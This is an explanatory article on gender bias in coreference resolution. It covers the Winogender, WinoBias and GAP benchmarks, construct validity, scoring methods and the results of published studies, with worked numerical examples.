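# Gender bias in coreference resolution, and whether bias benchmarks measure what they claim

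## Coreference, gender bias and what makes a test valid

In natural language processing, coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. English has separate pronouns for men and women, so researchers can change "he" to "she" in a sentence and see whether a program picks a different person. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of test sentences based on this idea. Zhao and colleagues built a similar set, WinoBias, the same year. Both groups found that programs relied on stereotypes about who does which job. Such tests became a common way to quantify bias in language systems, and researchers have since argued about what the results mean.

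### How a program finds the antecedent

Linguists call an expression that picks out a person or thing a mention. There are several in this sentence, adapted from an example in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026): "Victoria Chen of Megabucks Banking saw her pay jump when the 38-year-old became the company's president." "Victoria Chen", "her" and "the 38-year-old" are mentions of the same woman, so they form a cluster. "Megabucks Banking" and "the company" form another cluster, and "her pay" stands alone. The antecedent of "her" is "Victoria Chen", the expression that the pronoun refers back to. Antecedents usually come first, but in "Before she left, Dorothy locked the door", the antecedent follows its pronoun.

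In the most common design for a dedicated coreference program, the program gives every earlier mention a score as a possible antecedent. For a mention *i* and a candidate *j*, the score is

s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + c(i, j)

where m rates how likely a stretch of words is to be a mention at all, and c rates how well the two fit together. A dummy candidate, standing for "no antecedent", has a fixed score of 0. The program then picks the highest scorer. The choice is all or nothing, so a slight tilt in c can produce the same output as an overwhelming one.

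To grade a program, researchers compare its links with links that people have marked by hand. Precision is the share of the program's links that are right, and recall is the share of the right links that the program found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A program that draws four links, three of them right, in a text with six correct links has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. (The usual headline figure for coreference averages three F1 scores, which count the links and clusters in different ways.)

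Gender is a useful cue for resolving coreference. If a text mentions Maryam and a theorem, "she" can only be Maryam. But English occupation nouns such as "doctor" carry no grammatical gender, so using the cue with them means guessing the person's gender. In "The doctor asked the visitor to wait because she still had one patient to see," readers know that "she" is the doctor, and they would know it just as well if the pronoun were "he".

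A simple probability calculation shows how a program can go wrong here. The odds that "she" refers to the doctor rather than the visitor are the odds from the rest of the sentence, multiplied by how often "she" is used for doctors relative to visitors. Rudinger and colleagues cite a list of noun genders, compiled from web news, that many coreference programs used, in which 9.2% of mentions of "doctor" are female. If half of all visitors are women, the multiplier for "she" is 0.092/0.5, or about 0.18, so the rest of the sentence must favour the doctor by more than five to one for the program to answer correctly. For "he" the multiplier is about 1.8, so the program can choose the doctor even if it gets almost no information from the rest of the sentence.

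Few programs do this calculation explicitly, but a program trained on text can learn something close to it. If the sentence itself gave odds of a hundred to one for the doctor, a program that had learned the same statistic would still answer correctly for both pronouns. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a program has no stereotyped association.

### The surgeon riddle

People make a closely related mistake. In a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The most likely explanation is that the surgeon is his mother. Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022), in *When a stereotype dumbfounds*, gave the riddle to a nationally representative sample of Americans, and 82% of those who had not heard it before failed to name the mother. About half proposed some other father,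 and others suggested a ghost or a priest. The psychologist Deborah Belle reports in *Have you heard this one?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that fewer than a third of the US college students she describes named the mother, although most of the students had mothers with jobs and nearly half called themselves feminists.

Rudinger and colleagues open their paper with the same riddle and show that a rule-based program from Stanford links "the surgeon" to a masculine pronoun and to a neutral one, but not to the feminine one. The parallel is good but not exact, because the program chooses among mentions in the text, while a person solving the riddle has to think of a mother it never mentions.

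The riddle is also hard to score, because a stepfather, or a second father in a same-sex couple, is a valid answer. Someone who fails to say "mother" has not strictly made an error. Janowska-Widomska, Krawczyk and Maison, in *Can a Professor Be a Woman?* (2026), dealt with this by running the riddle in both directions. In their version, a young person is sitting in a car beside a parent when a professor telephones and calls the young person "son" or "daughter". When the parent in the car was the father, 16.7% of the American students said the professor was the mother. When the parent in the car was the mother, 73.3% said the professor was the father. Step-parents and same-sex couples are possible answers in both versions, so the gap is much better evidence of a stereotype than the low figure alone. The paired pronoun tests use the same logic. Researchers compare results on minimal pairs,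 which are sentences that differ in only one element, here the gender of a pronoun.

### Where the task matters

Mistakes about pronouns can cause errors in other language tasks. Spanish speakers can leave out the pronoun before a verb, so a translator into English has to supply one. Jurafsky and Martin cite an article in the newspaper *El País* about a female professor, in which machine translation rendered "dice" as "he says". A program that extracts facts from an encyclopedia has to identify who "she" refers to before it can record that she was born in Warsaw. A summariser that drops a sentence and replaces a pronoun with a name can credit the wrong person with an achievement.

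Older software usually resolved coreference as a separate step, and researchers could inspect and grade its output. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, do it while reading a prompt and need not produce a list of clusters, so researchers generally have to test them by asking questions. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of such prompts, including one that asks what the pronoun refers to "in the following sentence". The model then has to understand the question as well as the sentence, and a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding either.

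### Three things that people call gender bias

The phrase "gender bias" covers at least three things in this literature. They come apart more easily than one might expect.

Unequal accuracy means that a program resolves pronouns of one gender better than those of another. For example, a program might resolve 90% of masculine pronouns correctly but only 70% of feminine ones, whatever the occupation. It would serve women worse without using any stereotype about jobs. In a text where one pronoun in five is feminine, the program's overall accuracy would still be fairly high, at 86%.

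A program relies on stereotypes when it uses assumptions about which gender does what. Suppose another program gets 90% right when pronoun and job fit the stereotype and 60% right when they clash, for men and women alike. On a balanced test, it would be 75% accurate for both "he" and "she", so someone who checked only for equal accuracy would miss its reliance on stereotypes.

Harm to people depends on what happens once somebody uses the output. Researchers commonly divide it into two kinds, a division that van der Wal and colleagues take from Barocas and colleagues (2017). Allocational harm (they write "allocative") is the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities such as jobs, money or services. If a recruitment tool reads a reference letter and credits a woman's project to her male colleague, she could miss out on an interview. Representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyped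 portrayal of a group, or a failure to recognise the group at all. The professor who became "he" in translation is a small example, even if nobody lost a job as a result. A program that behaves differently for men and women does not necessarily cause either harm. As van der Wal and colleagues point out, a system that detects heart disease ought to take a patient's sex into account.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

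Researchers can count correct answers on a set of sentences, but they cannot directly observe a tendency to stereotype. Psychologists have long had this difficulty with intelligence and personality, and they call something they want to measure but cannot observe a construct. An operationalisation is the concrete procedure that stands in for the construct, such as an IQ test for intelligence or, here, a set of test sentences plus a rule for scoring the answers. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores support conclusions about the construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits the idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set it out in 1955.

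Jacobs and Wallach (2019; conference version 2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this framework to the study of fair algorithms. They argue that many of the harms in that field arise when people confuse a construct with its operationalisation. Their clearest case comes from American health care, where developers built models to find the patients who most needed extra help and used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Equally ill patients cost less if they had poor access to doctors. Black and white patients with equal predicted costs therefore did not have equal health, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. This could happen even if the models predicted cost very accurately, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

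One can write any score as a sum:

observed score = true value + systematic error + random error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges of text, links systematic error to validity problems and random error to reliability problems. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or makes a trivial change to it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a respected New York teacher who received 6 out of 100 from a scoring model one year and 96 the next, though nobody's teaching changes that much in a year. A reliable pronoun test would give the same score if a researcher replaced "asked the visitor to wait" with "told the visitor to wait". Averaging over many sentences reduces random error but not systematic error.

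Validity has several aspects, and Jacobs and Wallach treat each as a matter of degree. The table lists the aspects that matter most for pronoun tests, with invented examples.

| Aspect of validity | What it requires | Example from a pronoun test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible. | A program that never links "she" to "surgeon" should not come out as free of stereotypes. |
| Content | The test covers the whole construct. Its substantive part requires relevant ingredients and no others. | A test of "gender bias" with only "he", "she" and job titles omits people who use "they" and stereotypes about anything except work. |
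| Convergent | The scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct. | Two tests of occupational stereotyping should rank the same programs in roughly the same order. |
| Discriminant | The scores do not track some other construct. | A model too weak to follow the question answers at random, shows no gap between "he" and "she", and looks unbiased. |
| Predictive | The scores forecast something outside the test. | Programs with a larger gap should turn more female doctors into "he" when they translate news. |
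| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable. | A company that cites a good score as proof of fairness may stop checking its hiring tool. |

Jacobs and Wallach also list hypothesis validity, the degree to which scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct. Some traditions treat hypothesis validity as part of predictive validity.

Convergent validity is probably the easiest kind to misread. It requires agreement with measures that researchers have already validated, but van der Wal and colleagues observe that no such gold standard exists for bias in language models. Two tests can agree because they share a flaw. If both base their stereotypes on employment statistics, for example, both will get the stereotype wrong for any job that women mostly do but people still picture as a man's.

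The surgeon riddle shows how hard these judgments can be even with human subjects. In the national sample, the share who failed to identify the surgeon as the mother fell from 82% to 63% when "son" became "child". Morehouse and colleagues conclude that neutral wording weakens the stereotype's influence, which would be a real change in what the riddle is meant to measure. A sceptic could say that the riddle is unreliable because changing one word moved the score by 19 points. The two figures alone cannot show which interpretation is right, and the same ambiguity arises whenever a rewording shifts a program's score. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats sensitivity to prompt wording as a reliability problem.

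Janowska-Widomska and colleagues asked their students how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to an organisation that supports women in education. The amounts were not significantly related to the students' answers to the riddle. This is only modest evidence that the riddle does not predict behaviour, since a donation also depends on generosity and on how much a student needs the money.

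Some researchers conclude that the field should drop the vague word "bias" and study stereotyping and harm directly. Van der Wal and colleagues accept that the debate has to start with harm, but they defend measuring a model's internal biases too. Developers use one language model for many purposes, and a finding about harm in one may not carry over to another. Knowing about an internal bias would at least give people something to look for. The defence is reasonable, but it works only if the measure captures the bias it is meant to and that bias is connected to what happens in use. A test could meet either condition without the other. It might accurately capture stereotyping in sentences unlike anything that users write, or it might predict harm only because weak programs do badly at everything.

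The evidence on pronoun tests therefore needs to show whether the score measures stereotyping and whether it predicts harm to the people who use these systems or whom these systems describe.

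## Paired-sentence experiments: Winogender and WinoBias

Both 2018 tests take their form from the Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 as a test of machine understanding. A typical one reads "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful." Readers easily tell that "he" is Martin, and that "he" would be Pete if "because" were changed to "although". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program needs information about envy to pick the right name. Rudinger et al. and Zhao et al. independently adapted the puzzle by varying the gender of the pronoun, which should not change the answer.

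### Building the sentences

Winogender covers 60 jobs with one-word names, such as "engineer" and "librarian". For each job, Rudinger and colleagues wrote two templates containing a worker, another person and a pronoun. The paramedic's templates both begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". If the sentence continues "knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic, and if it continues "was already dead", "she" is the passenger. Each template has a second version that refers to the other person as "someone", and each version comes with "she", "he" and "they". That makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences.

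Ten crowdworkers then answered every sentence. Of their 7,200 responses, 94.9% matched the intended answer, and the majority vote matched it for 718 of the 720 sentences. The two exceptions both used "they". The workers found genuine Winograd schemas harder, with 86.5% agreement. Most people fail the surgeon riddle when they first hear it, but the workers made few mistakes on these sentences, presumably because the end of the sentence makes the answer clear before a stereotype can have much effect.

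WinoBias is larger, with 3,160 sentences split evenly between development and final testing. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*. Researchers on the project wrote the sentences, and they did not report a crowdworker check. Each sentence pairs two of 40 occupations, one held mostly by women in the US and one held mostly by men. For example, a sentence is pro-stereotypical if the correct answer links "she" to a nurse, and anti-stereotypical if it links "he" to a nurse. Secretaries (95% women) and carpenters (2%) are clear cases, but because the cutoff is a bare majority, editors (52%) count as a female occupation and salespeople (48%) as a male one. Few people can have much of a stereotype about either.

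The sentences come in two types. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) discusses a representative item in which one worker hires another because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed. To resolve the pronoun, a program has to connect being overwhelmed with hiring help. Type 2 sentences can be solved from grammar. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reproduces the example "The accountant met the janitor and wished her well", where "her" cannot refer to the accountant because English would then require "herself".

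WinoBias is the harsher test because it puts two occupations in one sentence. In the earlier example of the doctor and the visitor, changing "she" to "he" shifted the odds about tenfold towards the doctor. If the visitor were a nurse, and 90% of the nurses in the text were women, the same change would shift the odds almost ninetyfold. The same program could therefore look much worse on WinoBias than on Winogender.

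These sentences are so plain that they sound artificial. The documentation for AllenNLP, a software library for language research, describes WinoBias as "effectively a toy dataset". That is fair, although the simplicity also lets researchers change the pronoun while keeping everything else the same.

### Scoring the paramedic

Most paramedics in the United States are men. Suppose that an imaginary program gives the following answers to the paramedic sentences.

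| Ending | Second person | Right answer | Answer for "he" | Answer for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knew it was too late | the passenger | paramedic | paramedic | paramedic |
| knew it was too late | someone | paramedic | paramedic | someone |
| was already dead | the passenger | passenger | passenger | passenger |
| was already dead | someone | someone | paramedic | someone |

The program gets three out of four sentences right for "he" and three out of four for "she", so comparing accuracy reveals no bias. But its answer changes with the pronoun in two of the four pairs, and it links "he" to the paramedic three times and "she" only once. Rudinger and colleagues score each occupation by taking the percentage of "she" sentences in which the program links the pronoun to the worker and subtracting the same percentage for "he", which here gives 25 − 75 = −50. The scale runs from −100, for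 an occupation the program links only to "he", to +100, for one it links only to "she". A program with perfect answers scores 0, because each pronoun refers to the worker in half of the sentences.

They also single out "gotcha" sentences, in which the stereotype points to the wrong person. For a mostly male occupation, these are the sentences where "she" refers to the worker or "he" refers to the other person. The imaginary program gets two of its four gotcha sentences right and all four of the others, a gap of 50 percentage points. Following the stereotype does not improve accuracy on average, because every occupation appears equally often with every pronoun. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) identifies this balance as a strength of Winogender compared with other bias tests, whose sentences contain stereotyped pairings more often than chance.

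Under WinoBias's simpler rule, a program passes if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences within each type. In practice, Zhao and colleagues allowed small differences, and said that two retrained programs passed with gaps of between 1.1 and 2.5 F1 points on the development sentences.

### Why one changed word supports a causal claim

In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with the drug and without it. Researchers have to compare groups of patients and try to make the groups alike. Language programs do not present this difficulty, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out, because a researcher can run the same text under any change they like. If *f* is the program's output, the effect of the pronoun in one sentence is

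effect = f(sentence with "she") − f(sentence with "he")

The program, its settings and the remaining words are identical in both runs, so only the pronoun can explain a difference. Averaging the differences over all the pairs gives the pronoun's average causal effect for that set of sentences. This reasoning works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so researchers testing them may have to repeat each question many times.

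A third study from 2018, *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues), used the same logic but compared a program's internal scores instead of its answers, with sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late." For a neural program from the University of Washington, changing the pronoun moved the score by an average of 3.00 across occupations, ignoring direction. That program converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. A shift that large may still leave the answer unchanged when the sentence mentions only one person. If the doctor's score falls from 5 to 2, for example, it is still higher than the dummy candidate's 0. Winogender and WinoBias record only the answer, so they miss this kind of influence unless a second candidate's score is close behind.

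The causal claim is also narrower than it sounds, because the experiment changes a pronoun rather than a gender. "She" may be rarer than "he" in the program's training text, and "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Either fact could change an answer without any stereotype about jobs. To separate stereotyping from such effects, a test has to show that answers shift towards women for some occupations and towards men for others.

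### What the 2018 programs did

Rudinger and colleagues tested three programs: a rule-based one from Stanford, a statistical one from Berkeley that learned weights for hand-designed features, and a neural one. The rule-based program resolved "he" and "she" differently in 68% of the 240 sentence pairs, the statistical program in 28% and the neural program in 13%. In the table below, "other" means a sentence that is not a gotcha, and the last column averages the four accuracies.

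| Program | "She": other / gotcha (% right) | "He": other / gotcha (% right) | Overall (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3 / 10.0 | 51.7 / 37.5 | 34 |
| Statistical | 50.8 / 45.8 | 61.7 / 40.0 | 50 |
| Neural | 50.8 / 36.7 | 49.2 / 46.7 | 46 |

All three programs did worse on gotchas for both pronouns. The gap ranged from 2.5 points (the neural program with "he") to 28.3 points (the rule-based program with "she"). Each figure is based on 120 sentences, so the smallest gap amounts to three sentences.

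Overall, the programs also linked "he" to the worker more often than "she". The rule-based program linked "he" to the worker in 72% of sentences and "she" in 29%. The difference was smaller for the statistical program (71% against 63%) and the neural one (87% against 80%). The programs linked "they" to the worker least often, and the rule-based program did so in 1% of sentences.

A general preference for "he" is a bias but not a stereotype about particular jobs, and the gotcha score can mix up the two. A program that linked every "he" to the person with the job and every "she" to the other person would do worse on gotchas if most of the jobs on the list were mostly male, even though it treated nurses and plumbers alike. The 2018 programs' preferences also varied by occupation, rising and falling with employment statistics. WinoBias avoids the problem because both people in its sentences have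 jobs and half of its 40 occupations are mostly female.

*Stereotype and Skew* (2021) measured occupational stereotyping and general preference for one gender separately in six language models, by having them predict the missing pronoun in WinoBias sentences. The models' rankings on the two measures were almost exactly reversed. RoBERTa had the weakest general preference and the strongest stereotype, while DistilBERT had the strongest general preference and the weakest stereotype, so which of the two is "less biased" depends on the measure.

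Zhao and colleagues also tested a rule-based program from Stanford, the statistical program from Berkeley and a neural one. Their neural program was the one from the University of Washington that Lu and colleagues studied. These are the F1 scores on the development sentences, before any retraining.

| Program | Type 1: pro / anti | Gap | Type 2: pro / anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 / 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 / 29.2 | 21.3 |
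| Statistical | 66.7 / 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 / 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 / 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 / 75.2 | 13.5 |

The six gaps average 21.1 points, the paper's headline figure. On the sentences reserved for the final test, the average was about 18.3. The pattern held, and the rule-based program again had the largest gaps, but the statistical program's Type 1 gap fell from 10.6 to 4.6. All the gaps were statistically significant in both halves.

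Zhao and colleagues expected programs to do well on Type 2 sentences because the grammar helps, and the neural program did. But it still scored 13.5 points lower when the pronoun clashed with the stereotype than when it matched. For the statistical program, the gap was larger on Type 2 than on Type 1. So the programs relied on gender even when the grammar offered another cue, either because gender outweighed that cue or because they had never learned to use it.

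Comparing the two papers provides only a limited check on convergent validity, because the studies used different neural programs and different measures (the percentage of correct answers in one, F1 scores in the other), and each tested only three programs. The rule-based programs come out worst in both, which is encouraging. The neural program has a smaller average gotcha gap than the statistical one in the Winogender study, but a larger gap in the WinoBias study.

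The gap persists in newer programs. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports bias scores from 6.7 to 29.2 on WinoBias for five open-weight language models released in 2024 and 2025.

### When a program cannot do the task

The overall accuracies in the Winogender table make it hard to treat the test as a pure measure of bias. There are two people in each sentence, so guessing between them would be right half the time. The statistical program matched that rate and the other two did worse, partly because a program can also link the pronoun to nobody.

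The neural program's figures suggest that it made little use of the sentences' content. It linked "he" to the worker 87% of the time, although the worker is the right answer in only half of the sentences. Even if it got all of that half right, it must have chosen the worker in at least 74% of the sentences where the other person was the right answer. Its low rate of changed answers, 13%, is therefore partly due to a tendency to choose the worker regardless of the sentence. A program that always chose the worker would change no answers and have no gotcha gap, with an accuracy of 50%.

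Random guessing distorts the results in the opposite direction. A program that tossed a coin for every sentence would change its answer in about half of the pairs, far more often than the statistical or neural program, but its gotcha gap would average zero. The share of changed pairs is therefore a poor measure of stereotyping for a weak program. The gotcha gap is a better measure because random errors tend to cancel.

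Winogender had the same problem in later use. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tasks that researchers used to rank models, included a version of the test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It reported a gender parity score, the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both sentences, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 100. *SuperGLUE* warns that a high parity score is meaningless without high accuracy. BERT, then a leading model, had a parity score of 97.8 but an accuracy of 51.7%.

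A highly accurate program cannot have a large gap. Half of the sentences are gotchas, so if a program's overall accuracy A is above 50%, its gap can be at most 2(1 − A). *WinoGrande* (2019) tested a version of RoBERTa trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. The program was 97.1% accurate on Winogender, so its gap could be at most 5.8 points. The actual gap was 0.8 points for each pronoun, or one sentence out of 120, and for "he" it went against the stereotype. The program did not make stereotyped errors on these sentences, but it made so few errors of any kind that the test gives little evidence of how it would do on harder ones.

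One way round this is to study the errors themselves. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) compared smaller and larger models within three families. The larger ones made fewer errors on Winogender, including fewer that depended on the pronoun. Yet the share of errors that followed the stereotype rose with size in every family. In the DeBERTa family, it rose from 17% for the smallest model to 41% for the largest, which made no pronoun-dependent errors against the stereotype. When RoBERTa and T5 models filled in the pronoun in sentences like "[blank] worked as a plumber", the larger models also had stronger stereotyped preferences.

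Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. The fill-in results support this conclusion, but the Winogender results may have a milder explanation. A model that gets better at understanding sentences will first stop making careless errors, leaving those where a stereotype strongly favors the wrong answer. The stereotyped share of errors would then rise even if the stereotype had not grown stronger. The number of stereotyped errors fell, and that number matters more than the share to someone named in the text.

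Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) tried to separate ability from bias item by item in *WinoPron*, a corrected and enlarged version of Winogender. They count a failure with one set of pronouns as bias only if the program resolves the same pair of templates correctly with another set, which is evidence that it understands the sentences. This removes a good deal of noise. It also reveals cases where the pronoun affects the output but gender stereotypes seem a poor explanation. One model, SpanBERT-base, linked "she" to a machinist too readily, and a larger version of the same model linked both "he" and "she" to a painter too readily.

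### Is a failure more informative than a pass?

Rudinger and colleagues describe their test as having "high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value". These terms, borrowed from medical testing, mean that failing Winogender is good evidence that a program is biased, but passing is poor evidence that it is free of bias. Zhao and colleagues write that WinoBias can "certify" that a system has gender bias, and add in a footnote that the converse may not hold. The SuperGLUE paper adopted the same view, and so did Gautam and colleagues.

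Neither of the 2018 papers estimated the two values, which in medicine depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a test flags 60% of biased programs and wrongly flags 10% of unbiased ones. If 90 programs in 100 are biased, 98% of those that fail are biased, but only 20% of those that pass are unbiased, which is the asymmetry the researchers describe. If only 10 in 100 are biased, the figures become 40% and 95%, and a pass is more trustworthy than a fail. The claim therefore depends partly on the assumption that most programs are biased. That assumption was reasonable for programs trained on ordinary text in 2018, but it is less obviously safe for a program whose developers have trained it to ignore gender.

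A better argument for trusting a failure needs no assumption about how common bias is. If "gender bias" means that a program's answers shift towards the stereotype when the pronoun changes, then a failure on WinoBias is a direct observation of the bias rather than a symptom of it. The neural program's 26.6-point gap was too large to put down to chance, and the gap was 27.2 points on a fresh set of sentences. Crowdworkers did almost perfectly on Winogender, so errors like these are not an unavoidable result of ambiguous English. Rudinger and colleagues argue that the programs overgeneralise about gender and so make errors that people do not make on the same sentences. The results support this, at least for programs with a substantial gap.

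This argument applies to a systematic gap over many sentences, not to every changed answer. A single pair shows only that a pronoun mattered once, and some of the original sentences have flaws that could cause errors for other reasons. The conclusion becomes more of an inference again as it moves further from the test sentences, for example to stereotypes about parents or to how a program writes stories, and it then carries the uncertainty that the medical terms imply.

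The evidence that a pass means little is stronger. The models in *WikiCREM* (2019) choose an antecedent with the pronoun hidden, so its gender cannot affect the answer, and they show no bias on Winogender "by design". They may still associate surgeons with men, and that association could affect any task where they had to write the pronoun. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) provides more telling evidence because the pronoun was visible to the models it tested. These were 16 reward models, which grade chatbots' answers during training. Six had no detectable gender bias on Winogender, but three of those six significantly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet, a test that compares stereotyped sentences with alternatives. Across all 16 models, bias rankings on the two tests were only weakly correlated, and the rank correlation of 0.38 could easily be chance.

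The pass on Winogender settles very little, whether or not StereoSet is a sound test. If StereoSet is sound, the failures on it count against the pass. StereoSet could be faulty, but anyone who dismisses it for this reason has accepted that failing a bias test is not informative in itself, and would have to show why Winogender is an exception.

Failing the test does not show how much the failure matters once people use the program. Zhao and colleagues warn that stereotypes in training data could significantly affect performance for some groups, but their test does not measure that. They describe WinoBias as an adversarial setup, and when they reversed the genders in more ordinary text, the scores of the two programs they tried barely changed. *SuperGLUE* raises the opposite worry, that some biases that matter in real tasks may never show up in these sentences. *A Multilingual Perspective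 on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) observes that causal tests of this kind have defined bias as stereotyping and left other possible harms to future work.

To take invented numbers, suppose a hospital's software resolves 100,000 pronouns a month, and 1% of them occur in sentences as tricky as Type 1. If half of those 1,000 pronouns run against the stereotype, and the software gets an extra 27 in every hundred of that half wrong, the stereotype causes about 135 errors a month. If the share of tricky sentences were 0.01%, it would cause one or two. WinoBias can help estimate the extra error rate, but it doesn't measure how common such sentences are or whether the errors would harm anyone.

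## Tests drawn from natural text, and the problem of unequal halves

To find out how often stereotypes cause errors in ordinary writing, researchers can reverse the genders in a large body of text and grade the program on both versions. Zhao and colleagues did this with OntoNotes, the general-purpose collection of hand-marked English text that their programs were trained on. They replaced names with codes such as "E1", swapped "he" with "she", "mother" with "father" and so on, and changed nothing else. The neural program scored 66.4 F1 on the original text and 65.9 on the reversed text. The statistical program's score fell from 61.3 to 60.3.

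The neural program in this check was a version that Zhao and colleagues had retrained on text with coded names. It looked almost unbiased here, but on WinoBias it still scored 21.3 points lower on anti-stereotypical Type 1 sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones.

Perhaps the paired sentences exaggerate the problem. Their writers removed nearly every clue that normally helps a reader, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that programs often ignore gender when they have enough other evidence. If so, the original program's gap of 26.6 points reflects conditions it seldom meets.

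The other possibility is that ordinary text hides the problem. As an invented example, suppose that gender can change the program's decision for 2% of the pronouns in a text, that all of these fit the stereotype before the reversal, and that the program does 26.6 points worse on them afterwards. Its overall score then falls by 0.02 × 26.6, or about 0.5 points, the same as the drop in the real experiment. In practice, some of these pronouns would clash with the stereotype at first, and reversing those would help the program. If two-thirds fit and one-third clash, the net fall is less than 0.2 points.

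Zhao and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the bias because the swapping rules themselves cause some mistakes. That reasoning seems backwards, since clumsy swaps would normally make the reversed text harder and widen the gap. The partial cancelling in the example is a better reason to think the figure is too low.

Both readings fit the data, and under either one, stereotypes cause few errors in text like OntoNotes. They lead to different predictions for other kinds of text. Reference letters, for instance, often mention people's jobs, so their share of vulnerable pronouns could be well above 2%. To test which reading is right, researchers needed natural sentences in which the pronoun is hard to resolve, including enough sentences about women.

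### GAP

Webster, Recasens and colleagues at Google set out to collect such sentences in *Mind the GAP* (2018). They complained that easy cases in OntoNotes, such as a repeated name, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns and so obscure how well programs handle those pronouns. Feminine pronouns are also scarce in the older test sets. They make up less than 25% of the gendered pronouns in the test portion of OntoNotes, and 12% in WikiCoref, a set of 30 Wikipedia articles. With so few, a program can score well overall while doing poorly on them.

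The GAP test (short for "gendered ambiguous pronouns") consists of passages from Wikipedia, each containing a pronoun and two names of the same gender. In one, a man called McFerran owns a horse farm, and after "his" death John E. Green acquires it. "His" could refer to either man, so a program has to work out which of them died.

Webster and colleagues searched Wikipedia automatically for passages with a pronoun after, between or before two names, and found nine with masculine pronouns for every one with a feminine pronoun. Fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in films and television. The researchers oversampled the feminine passages until the ratio was 1:1, then had three people label each of 8,604 passages. All three agreed on 73% of them. After discarding unclear cases and restoring the balance, they had 4,454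 passages, each with two candidate names, for a total of 8,908 pronoun-name pairs.

GAP's bias score is a ratio:

bias = F1 on feminine pronouns ÷ F1 on masculine pronouns

A score of 1 means equal accuracy, and a score below 1 means the program does worse on women. Webster and colleagues took four existing programs, all trained on OntoNotes, and ran them on GAP's development passages and on the pronouns in OntoNotes that refer to named people.

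| Program | GAP: masculine / feminine F1 | GAP ratio | OntoNotes: masculine / feminine F1 | OntoNotes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, Stanford | 55.4 / 45.5 | 0.82 | 47.7 / 53.2 | 1.12 |
| Statistical, Stanford | 58.5 / 51.3 | 0.88 | 64.3 / 63.9 | 0.99 |
| Neural, 2016 | 68.4 / 59.9 | 0.88 | 61.9 / 58.0 | 0.94 |
| Neural, University of Washington, 2017 | 67.2 / 62.2 | 0.92 | 68.9 / 51.9 | 0.75 |

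On GAP, all four programs do worse on women than on men, and the Washington program comes closest to parity. On OntoNotes, the Washington program has by far the largest gap, and the rule-based program does better on women than on men. Someone choosing the fairest program would therefore pick a different one depending on the test.

Webster and colleagues suspect that the shortage of women in OntoNotes explains the Washington program's low ratio there, but they did not investigate. The shortage also makes the ratio less reliable. The feminine score on OntoNotes covers 1,095 pairs, but these come from only 104 clusters, or roughly ten pairs for each woman. The masculine pairs come from 403 clusters, with about five pairs each. A program that loses track of a few women in long documents will miss many pairs at once, so the feminine score is much noisier than a score based on 1,095 independent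 pairs.

The candidates in GAP's passages are names, not occupations, so the ratio measures unequal accuracy between genders rather than reliance on job stereotypes, which WinoBias measures.

Scores on GAP rose quickly. *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task* (Attree, 2019) reports that the winning program reached 92.5 F1, with a ratio of 0.97, in a 2019 contest where entrants could start from the two marked names. Human performance was 96.6. The program in *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2019) reached 92. Some of this success may be specific to GAP, since *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* mentions reports that programs trained on GAP generalise poorly to other datasets.

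### A biased score from an unbiased guesser

Webster and colleagues found that a program that picked names at random had a ratio of 0.90, although random guessing cannot favour either gender. They attributed this to extra names in the feminine passages, which make a random guess more likely to be wrong. When the program could choose only between the two marked names, the ratio became 1.06. Under the same restriction, the ratio for a simple grammatical rule, which links a pronoun to a name in the same role (subject with subject, object with object), went from 0.94 to 1.00.

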